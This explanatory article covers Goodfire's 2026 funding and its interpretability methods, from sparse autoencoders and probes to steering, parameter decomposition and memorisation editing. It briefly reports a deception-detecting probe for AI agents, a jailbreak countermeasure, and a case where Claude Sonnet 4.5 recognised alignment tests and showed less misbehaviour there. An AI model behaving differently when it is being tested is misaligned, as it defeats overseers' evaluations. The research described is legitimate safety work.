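# Goodfire's $150 million funding round and its plan to design AI models with interpretability

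## What interpretability is and what Goodfire does

On 5 February 2026 Goodfire, a research company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, set out a plan to build AI models using interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can look at every number inside it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives this complete access as a main reason to expect progress, contrasting it with the imperfect measurements biologists have of the systems they study. But a large model contains billions of numbers, and no programmer gave any of them a meaning. Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns in those numbers correspond to something a person can name, and how the network uses them.

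### How a language model computes and learns

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that then stay the same from one input to the next. For each input, the model uses the weights to compute intermediate lists of numbers, called activations. A list of n activations is also a point in n-dimensional space, and most interpretability methods rely on that geometry.

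Current language models are mostly transformers. The description of them that interpretability researchers tend to use comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, written at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, the embedding. It then runs a stack of blocks (GPT-3 has 96 layers), each with an attention layer followed by an MLP, or multilayer perceptron. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, while the MLP works on each position separately. Neither of them overwrites the list. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the model holds, for each token, the sum

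embedding + output of first layer + output of second layer + …

This running sum is the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last block, one more matrix turns the sum into a score for each possible next token. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer puts there stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

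Neurons are in the MLP layers, and each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which has one value for each token.

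The weights start out random. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous amount of text, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong each prediction was. The training program then computes the gradient: the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the loss most. It moves the weights a small step the opposite way and repeats. (One can compute a gradient for activations in the same manner, by asking which small change to them would raise the loss.)

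Pretraining leaves a model that knows a great deal but is bad at doing what people ask. Post-training is the work that comes after, which Verma (2026) splits into stages in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on examples of good answers. Preference tuning pushes the model towards answers preferred by a judge, which is either a person or a small model trained to predict people's preferences. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and the update makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the goal as maximising E[r(o)], the average reward r over outputs o that the model produces. The reward can come from a fixed rule, such as checking a sum against its known answer, or from a learned judge,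 so some preference tuning is also a kind of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning lets a model find strategies that nobody demonstrated, but it optimises whatever the reward measures, including the reward's errors. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The feedback is also limited, often to a single score for a long piece of work. Goodfire has a broader complaint about current training, writing that developers feed in data and watch the loss curves, and for the most part "we don't know why things change or how they change".

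### Features and superposition

Studying a network by writing down what each neuron responds to often works poorly, because a single neuron can respond to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They found another, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

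Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a concept that the network represents internally, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In the classic illustration, subtracting the embedding for "man" from the embedding for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen". A single neuron also corresponds to a direction, along its own axis, but a feature can point in any direction. The term is loosely defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions of a feature and does not fully commit to any of them.

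A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but many more fit if the angles can be slightly off. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks use this to store more features than they have neurons, representing each feature as a direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others seem to be faintly present too.

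Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to do by hand. Put three features in a plane, which is to say in a layer with two neurons, and point them 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of an activation with a feature's direction measures how much of that feature the activation contains. Each of these three directions has length 1, so its dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is cos 120° = −0.5. If the input contains only feature 1, at strength 1, the activation is w₁ and the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference. ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0, so in this example two dimensions represent three features without error.

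The arrangement causes errors when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so ReLU leaves the correct pair at half their true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an input that contains none of them, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the activation. How well the arrangement works therefore depends on how rare the features are. If each one occurs independently in 1% of inputs, about 99% of the inputs that contain any of the three contain only one, so these errors are rare and the arrangement is worthwhile.

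Small networks find such arrangements through ordinary training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny ReLU networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions than there were features, and then recover the list. A network kept only the most important features, one per dimension, when features occurred often, but it packed in extra ones when they were rare, arranging them as opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons. These were toy models, though, and the researchers wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

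Polysemantic neurons don't settle the matter either. If two features are at right angles, each lined up with one neuron, and both are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features still don't overlap. The dispute extends to Goodfire, where Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons.

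### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

If features do overlap, researchers need a way to separate them without knowing beforehand what they are. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that they train for this job on the activations of the first. For an activation x it computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

and training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to reduce

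loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a code f, a list that is usually much longer than x and is almost all zeros. The second line rebuilds x from f. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and x̂ is a sum of the few directions whose entries in f are not zero. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty weighted by λ, which the researcher chooses.

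Without the penalty the code would be close to meaningless, as the triangle shows. Its three directions add up to zero, so the activation w₁ is also equal to 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃, and to 3w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃, and so on without end. All of these reconstruct x perfectly. But the penalty is λ for the first, 4λ for the second and 7λ for the third, and so training favours the description that uses one feature. (The penalty also drags that feature's value a little below its true size, which later designs try to avoid.)

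Bricken and colleagues applied this to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 in detail. Training produces a numbered list of features without names. To name one, a person looks at the passages of text where its value is highest, checks which next tokens it makes more likely, and writes a label. Looking at nearby features can also help. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found features for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors and Hitchcock's *Vertigo* close to one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

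These labels are guesses that need testing. An autoencoder may split one of the network's features into several, and the researcher chooses the number of dictionary entries in advance. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary matches anything in the network.

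A probe is simpler, and is useful when researchers already know what to look for. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of activations and a threshold, fitted to labelled examples. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, includes a probe for falsification. The team replayed records of agents at work through the model GLM-4.7-Flash and fitted the probe to the activations in layer 27. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 on records from Google's Gemini, which means that it scores a random case with falsification higher than a random case without it about 98% of the time. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases of falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

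Probes can also respond to something other than the property they are meant to detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report spurious correlations and false positives on honest answers. They found that the choice of prompt used for the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variance in their deception probes' performance. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the network may not use it. Many properties of an input can be read from the activations of an untrained network with random weights.

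To find out whether a feature matters, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Steering does this by altering activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream, without changing the weights. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. This is better evidence for the label than passages about San Francisco that activate the feature, because it shows that the direction influences what the model writes.

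### The company and its legal form

Goodfire studies models with tools of this kind, sells that work to partners and publishes research. By the time of the round it had worked with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, whose genomics model Evo 2 it has analysed. It has built a platform, which it calls a "model design environment", that its researchers and customers share. The platform is meant for shaping and monitoring models, and for extracting scientific knowledge from models trained on scientific data. Goodfire says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

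Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to benefiting people other than its shareholders. The exact duties depend on where a company is incorporated. In Delaware, for example, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the founding certificate to name at least one specific benefit. Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. At least every two years, they must also give stockholders a statement on how well the company has promoted the benefit, but they don't have to make it public unless the company's certificate or bylaws require it.

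These duties are hard to enforce. A balancing decision meets the legal standard if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and in an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. The people the company is supposed to benefit cannot sue. In practice, the form allows directors to put the mission ahead of money more than it requires them to.

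That permission extends to selling the company. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of a public benefit corporation who approve a change of control do not have to maximise value for stockholders. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that a court cannot review their decision under the *Revlon* standard, which centres on getting the best price, because the statute requires these directors to balance several interests.

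## 2024 to 2025: the first funding rounds and the first methods

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho had started RippleMatch, a recruiting software company, in 2016 after a frustrating job search in his last year at Yale, and Balsam was its founding engineer. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, reports that both left in 2023, convinced that reducing the risks of AI was the most important thing to work on. That December, Ho argued on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, that AI safety needed more for-profit companies because they could grow faster than non-profits and raise money from different sources. He also expected start-ups that worked on short-term safety problems to be well placed to tackle long-term ones.

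McGrath brought the research experience, having helped found the interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He left Google in March 2024 to make interpretability "useful" by starting a company. He got to know Ho and Balsam after writing a document that matched many of their views.

Within about two months they had raised $7 million in a seed round, the first stage of outside investment in a start-up. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, which Goodfire announced on 15 August 2024. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) compared the planned product to "brain surgery" on a model. Developers would find the cause of a fault inside the model and correct it there, with less need to retrain it or try one prompt after another.

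The next round, a $50 million Series A led by Menlo Ventures, followed on 17 April 2025. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the other investors but doesn't give the size of its stake or how much it invested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supplied a statement calling mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse engineer what a network computes) "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Anthropic was already doing a lot of this research itself.

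### Ember

Part of the Series A money was for Ember, a hosted interface that Goodfire had launched on 23 December 2024. A customer's program sent text to Goodfire's servers, which ran a language model with a sparse autoencoder attached. Ember covered two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Contrary Research gives the prices as $1.90 per million tokens for models of the larger size and $0.35 for the smaller.

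Users could measure how strongly a feature was present in a text, or set its strength while the model was writing. Finding the right feature and strength was difficult. Users could search the features by label, or supply two sets of sample chats, with and without the behaviour they wanted, and have Ember rank the features that best distinguished them. An automatic mode, Auto Steer, took a short description of the desired behaviour and picked the features and their strengths.

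Most of the example applications combined measuring with steering. One program could counter jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, by detecting features typical of such prompts and then turning up the refusal feature. Goodfire reported that this made the model drastically more resistant to a standard set of jailbreak prompts without reducing its speed or performance. Another program stopped the model mid-sentence when a feature for the Coca-Cola brand became active, looked up information about the brand, and then let the model continue. A third program set features for celebrities to negative values, after which the model described Brad Pitt as "a very interesting character" and left out his fame and biography.

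Goodfire also used features as inputs to classifiers. For financial news, it built a small decision tree on three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The tree classified the sentiment of the news correctly 75% of the time. That result is hard to assess without the score of an ordinary classifier trained on the same articles, and such comparisons soon raised doubts about sparse autoencoders in general.

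Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could apply for access to them, according to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*. On 10 January 2025, the company openly released the autoencoders for both models.

By April 2025 Goodfire was describing Ember as a general platform for many kinds of model, and the version for two Llama models as an early demonstration. In May it released Paint with Ember, which let people edit pictures by painting any of 10,240 features onto a 16-by-16 grid inside an image model. Goodfire later began incorporating the work into a newer platform, Silico, according to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in a directory of programming interfaces.

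### The doubts about sparse autoencoders

Ember's usefulness depended on the quality of the features its autoencoders found. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare them with, so researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. In 2025 several groups tried a more practical test, comparing autoencoders with simpler methods on the same tasks.

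Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the DeepMind team that McGrath had helped to found, chose the task of detecting prompts that ask for something harmful. They expected autoencoders to do well at it. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, including numbers that reflect accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should pick up fewer of these patterns and therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

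They trained probes on 4,046 examples run through Google's Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, some with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fit them and passed a test on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

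The team trained another linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself, and it also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. This probe could use every number in the reconstruction, so the restriction to a few features can't be the whole explanation. The autoencoder seems to have discarded some of the information that the task needed.

The autoencoders did help the team clean its data. The team used them to find that its harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned to detect brackets instead of harmful content.

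Smith and colleagues wrote that the result on this one task would not have been enough by itself to change their plans. But other researchers were also reporting poor results, including on steering, the main thing Ember offered. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that even where autoencoders had looked promising, as in detecting spurious correlations and bad datasets, simple methods without them could do about as well. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both. The DeepMind team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority. It still considered autoencoders useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for, and Goodfire also went on using them. In October 2025 Goodfire described a system at the Japanese company Rakuten that used probes on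 autoencoder features to detect personal information.

By December 2025 the DeepMind team doubted the goal of reverse engineering models completely, as well as autoencoders. Nanda had once hoped to achieve this goal but had given up on it by July, when he gave an interview to the podcaster Rob Wiblin. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* the team announced a move to "pragmatic" interpretability. It would start from a safety problem, pick a measurable task that stands in for it, try the simplest methods first, and develop new ones only if those failed. The team wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach, and that the reconstruction error of autoencoders and similar methods "shows no signs of going away". It had spent most of 2024 on autoencoders, and thought it would have learned much faster by testing them on practical tasks than by improving their reconstruction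 scores.

Its main example came from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing "this is a test" from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had found the best direction by comparing the activations for just two contrasting prompts. Autoencoders had not produced a better one, despite all the field's work on them.

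Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one asked whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be used, and argued that researchers who only back work with foreseeable benefits will miss the most important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The autoencoder results don't settle the disagreement, because they are evidence that one method was oversold, and a better method might still make the larger goal reachable. The DeepMind team did not rule that out. It called ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several", and Goodfire was already pursuing it with a different method.

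### Splitting the weights into parts

An autoencoder describes only a network's activations. It can show that a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge at some layer, but not how the weights produced that representation or what later layers do with it. Parameter decomposition instead tries to write the weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the network needs for any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which was impractical for large networks. Each part was as big as the whole network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the memory. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many parts each input would need. The method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered, and such estimates are often inaccurate.

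Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published a cheaper and more stable version in June 2025. All three were at Goodfire by then, though Bushnaq and Braun had done most of the work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their method writes each weight matrix W as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where every u and v is a list of numbers and each product uvᵀ is a matrix of the same shape as W. Such a product is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind there is. Multiplying it by an activation x gives

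(v · x) u

so it measures how much of the direction v there is in x, and outputs that much of the direction u. If x contains none of v, the part contributes nothing. Storing it takes only two lists of numbers, which is where the saving in memory comes from.

The triangle from the previous section shows what a good split looks like. That network stored three features in two dimensions, using the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃. Its weight matrix has these as its columns:

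W = [ w₁ w₂ w₃ ]

The natural parts are three matrices that each keep one column of the original and have zeros elsewhere. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition never give more parts than the matrix's smaller dimension, so they would give at most two here, because the matrix has only two rows. Bushnaq and colleagues allow any number of parts, because a network with overlapping features needs more than that limit.

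When the input contained only feature 1, at strength 1, the three measurements were 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU removed the negative ones. Only the first part matters for this input. Shrinking the second and third parts by any amount moves the two negative numbers closer to zero, but ReLU still removes them, so the output remains 1, 0 and 0. Halving the first part reduces the first output from 1 to 0.25, because the network uses the weights twice, once to compress the input and once to measure the features.

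Nobody knows in advance which parts of a real network matter for a given input, so the method learns to predict this. Each part gets its own very small network, which takes v · x and outputs an importance g between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means the part has to stay as it is for that input, and 0 means it can be shrunk or deleted freely.

The training program tests these predictions by damaging the network. At each step it draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for every part, and multiplies the part by

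m = g + (1 − g) r

If g is 1, m is 1 and the part is unchanged. If g is 0.6, m can be anything from 0.6 to 1, and if g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. The program then runs the altered network and compares its output with the original network's.

Deleting every supposedly unimportant part would be a weaker test than removing a random amount of each. If one part adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant even though the network uses them. Removing random amounts usually takes away more of one part than of the other. The output then changes, and training raises the importance of both.

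The total loss is

faithfulness + β₁ × output error + β₂ × layerwise output error + β₃ × (g₁ᵖ + g₂ᵖ + g₃ᵖ + …)

where the researchers choose the power p and the three values of β. Faithfulness is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. It stops the method from inventing a new network that merely behaves like the old one. The output error measures how far the damaged network's answers are from the original's. Damaging every layer at once makes that measurement noisy, so the layerwise term repeats it with damage to one layer at a time.

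The last term keeps the number of parts in the description low by adding to the loss for each part that the network keeps for a given input. Training therefore lowers a part's importance until lowering it further would increase the loss from output error by more than it would reduce this term. Without the term, the program could avoid all output error by giving every part an importance of 1 and never damaging anything.

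### From toy models to a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on tiny networks whose correct parts they mostly knew. One network stored 5 features in 2 dimensions, and another stored 40 features in 10. On the smaller network, the method used 5 of the 20 parts available, one for each feature, and left the rest close to zero. In both networks, the parts' directions were correct to three decimal places and their sizes were within about 1% of correct. The older method had made its parts about 10% too small.

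To test for feature splitting, the tendency of sparse autoencoders to divide features more finely with a larger dictionary, they then inserted a matrix that passes its input through unchanged into the middle of each network. Parameter decomposition should resist feature splitting because the parts have to add up to the original weights. In the smaller network, the method split the extra matrix into two parts, the fewest that can add up to it, and left the other five parts as they were. The older method failed on this network.

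A harder test case was a network of 50 neurons that had learned to compute 100 simple functions, one for each input, by spreading every function over several neurons. In the weights leading into the neurons, the new method found 100 parts, one per function. In the weights leading out, it found 50 parts that always acted together, effectively one large part, where the older method had found about 100 separate parts. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the older result was wrong, and their version matches the network's behaviour more closely. But they also write that they had been unsure beforehand what the right answer for the outgoing weights was, so this half of the test is weaker evidence than the others.

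The results on the same network depended heavily on β₃, the penalty for keeping a part. When the researchers set it too low, several parts responded to each input, and when they set it too high, the single large part broke up into about 100 pieces. In a toy model they could tell which setting was right because they already knew the answer, but no such answer is known for a language model. The method also finds parts within one matrix at a time, so researchers still have to work out which parts belong together.

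In 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a whole language model. The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights and decomposed 24 of its matrices, leaving out the ones that convert tokens to activations and back. They changed the method in two main ways. Besides removing parts by random amounts, the program now follows the gradient to find the amounts that disturb the output most, within the limits set by the predicted importances. The loss also has a new penalty on parts that matter for many inputs, because a single rank-one part sometimes combined two unrelated jobs.

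The method had 38,912 parts available and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many of the parts respond to recognisable kinds of text. The researchers could also take apart attention layers, which has been difficult with methods based on activations. In one demonstration, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

The more parts the researchers removed, the less well the rest reproduced the model. The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the parts it was 2.72, and when the researchers randomly removed unimportant parts it was 2.84. When they kept only parts with an importance above 0.5, it rose to 3.02, a level the original model had passed after 8% of its training. Interpretability researchers would like to study this small set of parts, but it gives a much worse language model than the full set.

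The worst-case tests were harder still. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the damaged model's predictions moved from the original's. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160, at which point little of the original behaviour can be left. The search can remove only parts the method has marked as removable, so some combinations of those parts clearly do matter. The researchers say that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but they don't claim to have reached the right amount of resistance.

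The researchers also compared the method with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP layer's computation. Parameter decomposition gave a better language model for the same number of active parts. However, the researchers had trained it on the model's final output and the transcoders on one layer at a time. When they gave the methods matching objectives, parameter decomposition no longer had a clear lead, although it still held up better when the test differed from the training.

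In a May 2026 post, carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the team called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". But Shi and colleagues point out that the demonstrations so far have only reached a scale one to three orders of magnitude below the Gemma 2 models, which already have public sets of sparse autoencoders.

### Loss curvature and memorised text

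Goodfire also tried a quicker way of dividing up weights that works on much larger models because it doesn't have to learn the parts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the weights a model uses to recite its training text from those it uses for general skills. Goodfire presented the work on 6 November 2025 under the title "Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature".

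Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move a little in some direction. A direction in which the loss hardly changes is called flat. Earlier research had linked memorisation to sharp curvature. A model that has learned a passage word for word relies on precise values of some weights, so a small change to them stops it from reproducing the passage.

But that holds for one passage at a time. Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over a large sample of text, which reverses the pattern. If a direction has a curvature of 2 for every passage, its average is 2. If another direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average is only 0.1. Averaging therefore makes the weights for general skills look curved and the weights for reciting particular passages look flat.

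Measuring this exactly is out of the question, because the full table of curvatures has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights that means 7 billion of each. The researchers used an established approximation, K-FAC, which needs only two small tables for each weight matrix:

A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

Here a is the activation going into the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss at its output. From A one can compute a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of inputs, each with a number μ for how strongly typical inputs point along it. G gives directions u₁, u₂, … in the space of outputs, each with a number λ for how sensitive the loss is to changes along it. The weight matrix is then exactly

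W = sum over all i and j of Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

and the estimated curvature of each piece is λᵢμⱼ. These are rank-one parts again, but a fixed calculation supplies them, from about 20 million tokens of text. The calculation doesn't require anyone to label which passages the model has memorised.

To edit a matrix, the researchers sort its pieces by curvature, keep the most curved ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and delete the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training data is public, they did this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They then gave the model the openings of passages it had memorised and counted how often it continued them word for word. They also tested it on historical quotations that were not among the training passages used in the main test.

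They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns from a list of passages to forget which individual weights to switch off, and with a simple edit based on singular values, which deletes the weakest directions in a matrix and needs no data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
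|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| OLMo-2 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| Singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |
| Curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |

The edit nearly ended recitation of the training passages, and it carried over to the quotations far better than BalancedSubnet did. This is strong evidence that recitation of different texts relies on similar kinds of directions. The evidence for using curvature in particular is weaker. On the 7B model, the singular-value edit, which doesn't use curvature, did almost exactly as well, and curvature had a large advantage only on the 1B model's quotations. The curvature edit also made ordinary prediction worse, raising the 7B model's perplexity by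 20%. The researchers used examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit, so in practice the method still needs some labels.

The curvature edit did better in image classifiers, where the researchers could control what a network memorised. They trained a network with 86 million weights on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that it could only memorise. Before the edit, the network gave the false label for 81.6% of these photographs. Afterwards it gave the false label for 3.5% and the true label, which had not been paired with them in training, for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The singular-value edit reduced memorisation just as much, but it recovered fewer true labels (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new photographs.

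The edit to OLMo-2 7B affected tasks other than recitation, some much more than others. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on tests of logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions whose answers were in a text it was given. It kept 74% to 86% on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics.

The edited model's losses in mathematics seem to be mostly in arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, it produced the same reasoning as the original model and correctly reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220. On a harder set of mathematics questions its score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same benchmark hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many small sums, or that it may calculate them properly with directions it uses for little else, but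 their results don't distinguish between the two.

The edit generally did more damage to less common facts. The model still named the largest cities of countries and the lead singers of bands about as accurately as before, but its accuracy at naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use the edit to remove copyrighted or private text from a model. A direction looks flat when averaged over a large sample of text if few inputs depend on it, whether it supports a rarely needed fact or a memorised paragraph.

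## January 2026: an Alzheimer's signal found inside a biological model

Goodfire also uses interpretability to learn from models. A model that outperforms experts at a task may have learned patterns the experts missed, and if researchers can find those patterns inside the model, they can in principle teach them to people. But the model might do better only because it calculates faster, or because its test data contain a shortcut.

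### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

McGrath worked on an example of this at DeepMind, whose program AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomasev, McGrath and three colleagues looked inside AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players don't use, and then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

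AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers paired continuations it preferred with ones it rated lower, and recorded the network's activations along both. They then used convex optimisation, a kind of mathematical search that reliably finds the best solution, to find directions in the activations along which the preferred continuations scored higher, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

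The researchers used two filters to remove candidate concepts that couldn't be taught or that every strong player already knew. For the first, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where the concept was prominent, and kept the concept only if that version then got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. For the second, they compared each concept with the activations produced by human games and by AlphaZero's own games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better.

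According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved puzzles that involved the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. But the study was tiny and compared each player only with their own earlier score, so practice with unusual positions could explain some of the gain.

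Chess is also an unusually easy setting in which to try this. AlphaZero clearly plays better than people, and anyone can check a suggested move by playing on from it. To check an idea taken from a biological model, researchers need laboratory experiments or data from new patients.

### What Evo 2 has learned about genomes

Goodfire did its early work on biology with the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Arc's model Evo 2 was trained on DNA from all the main branches of life to predict the next letter of a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. The larger of its two original versions has 40 billion weights and can take in a million letters at once.

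In February 2025, Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* described a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 26 of Evo 2. It was a BatchTopK autoencoder, which uses no sparsity penalty. Instead, it processes B inputs together, keeps the kB largest feature values across them, and sets the rest to zero. An input therefore has k active features on average, but a complicated one can have more.

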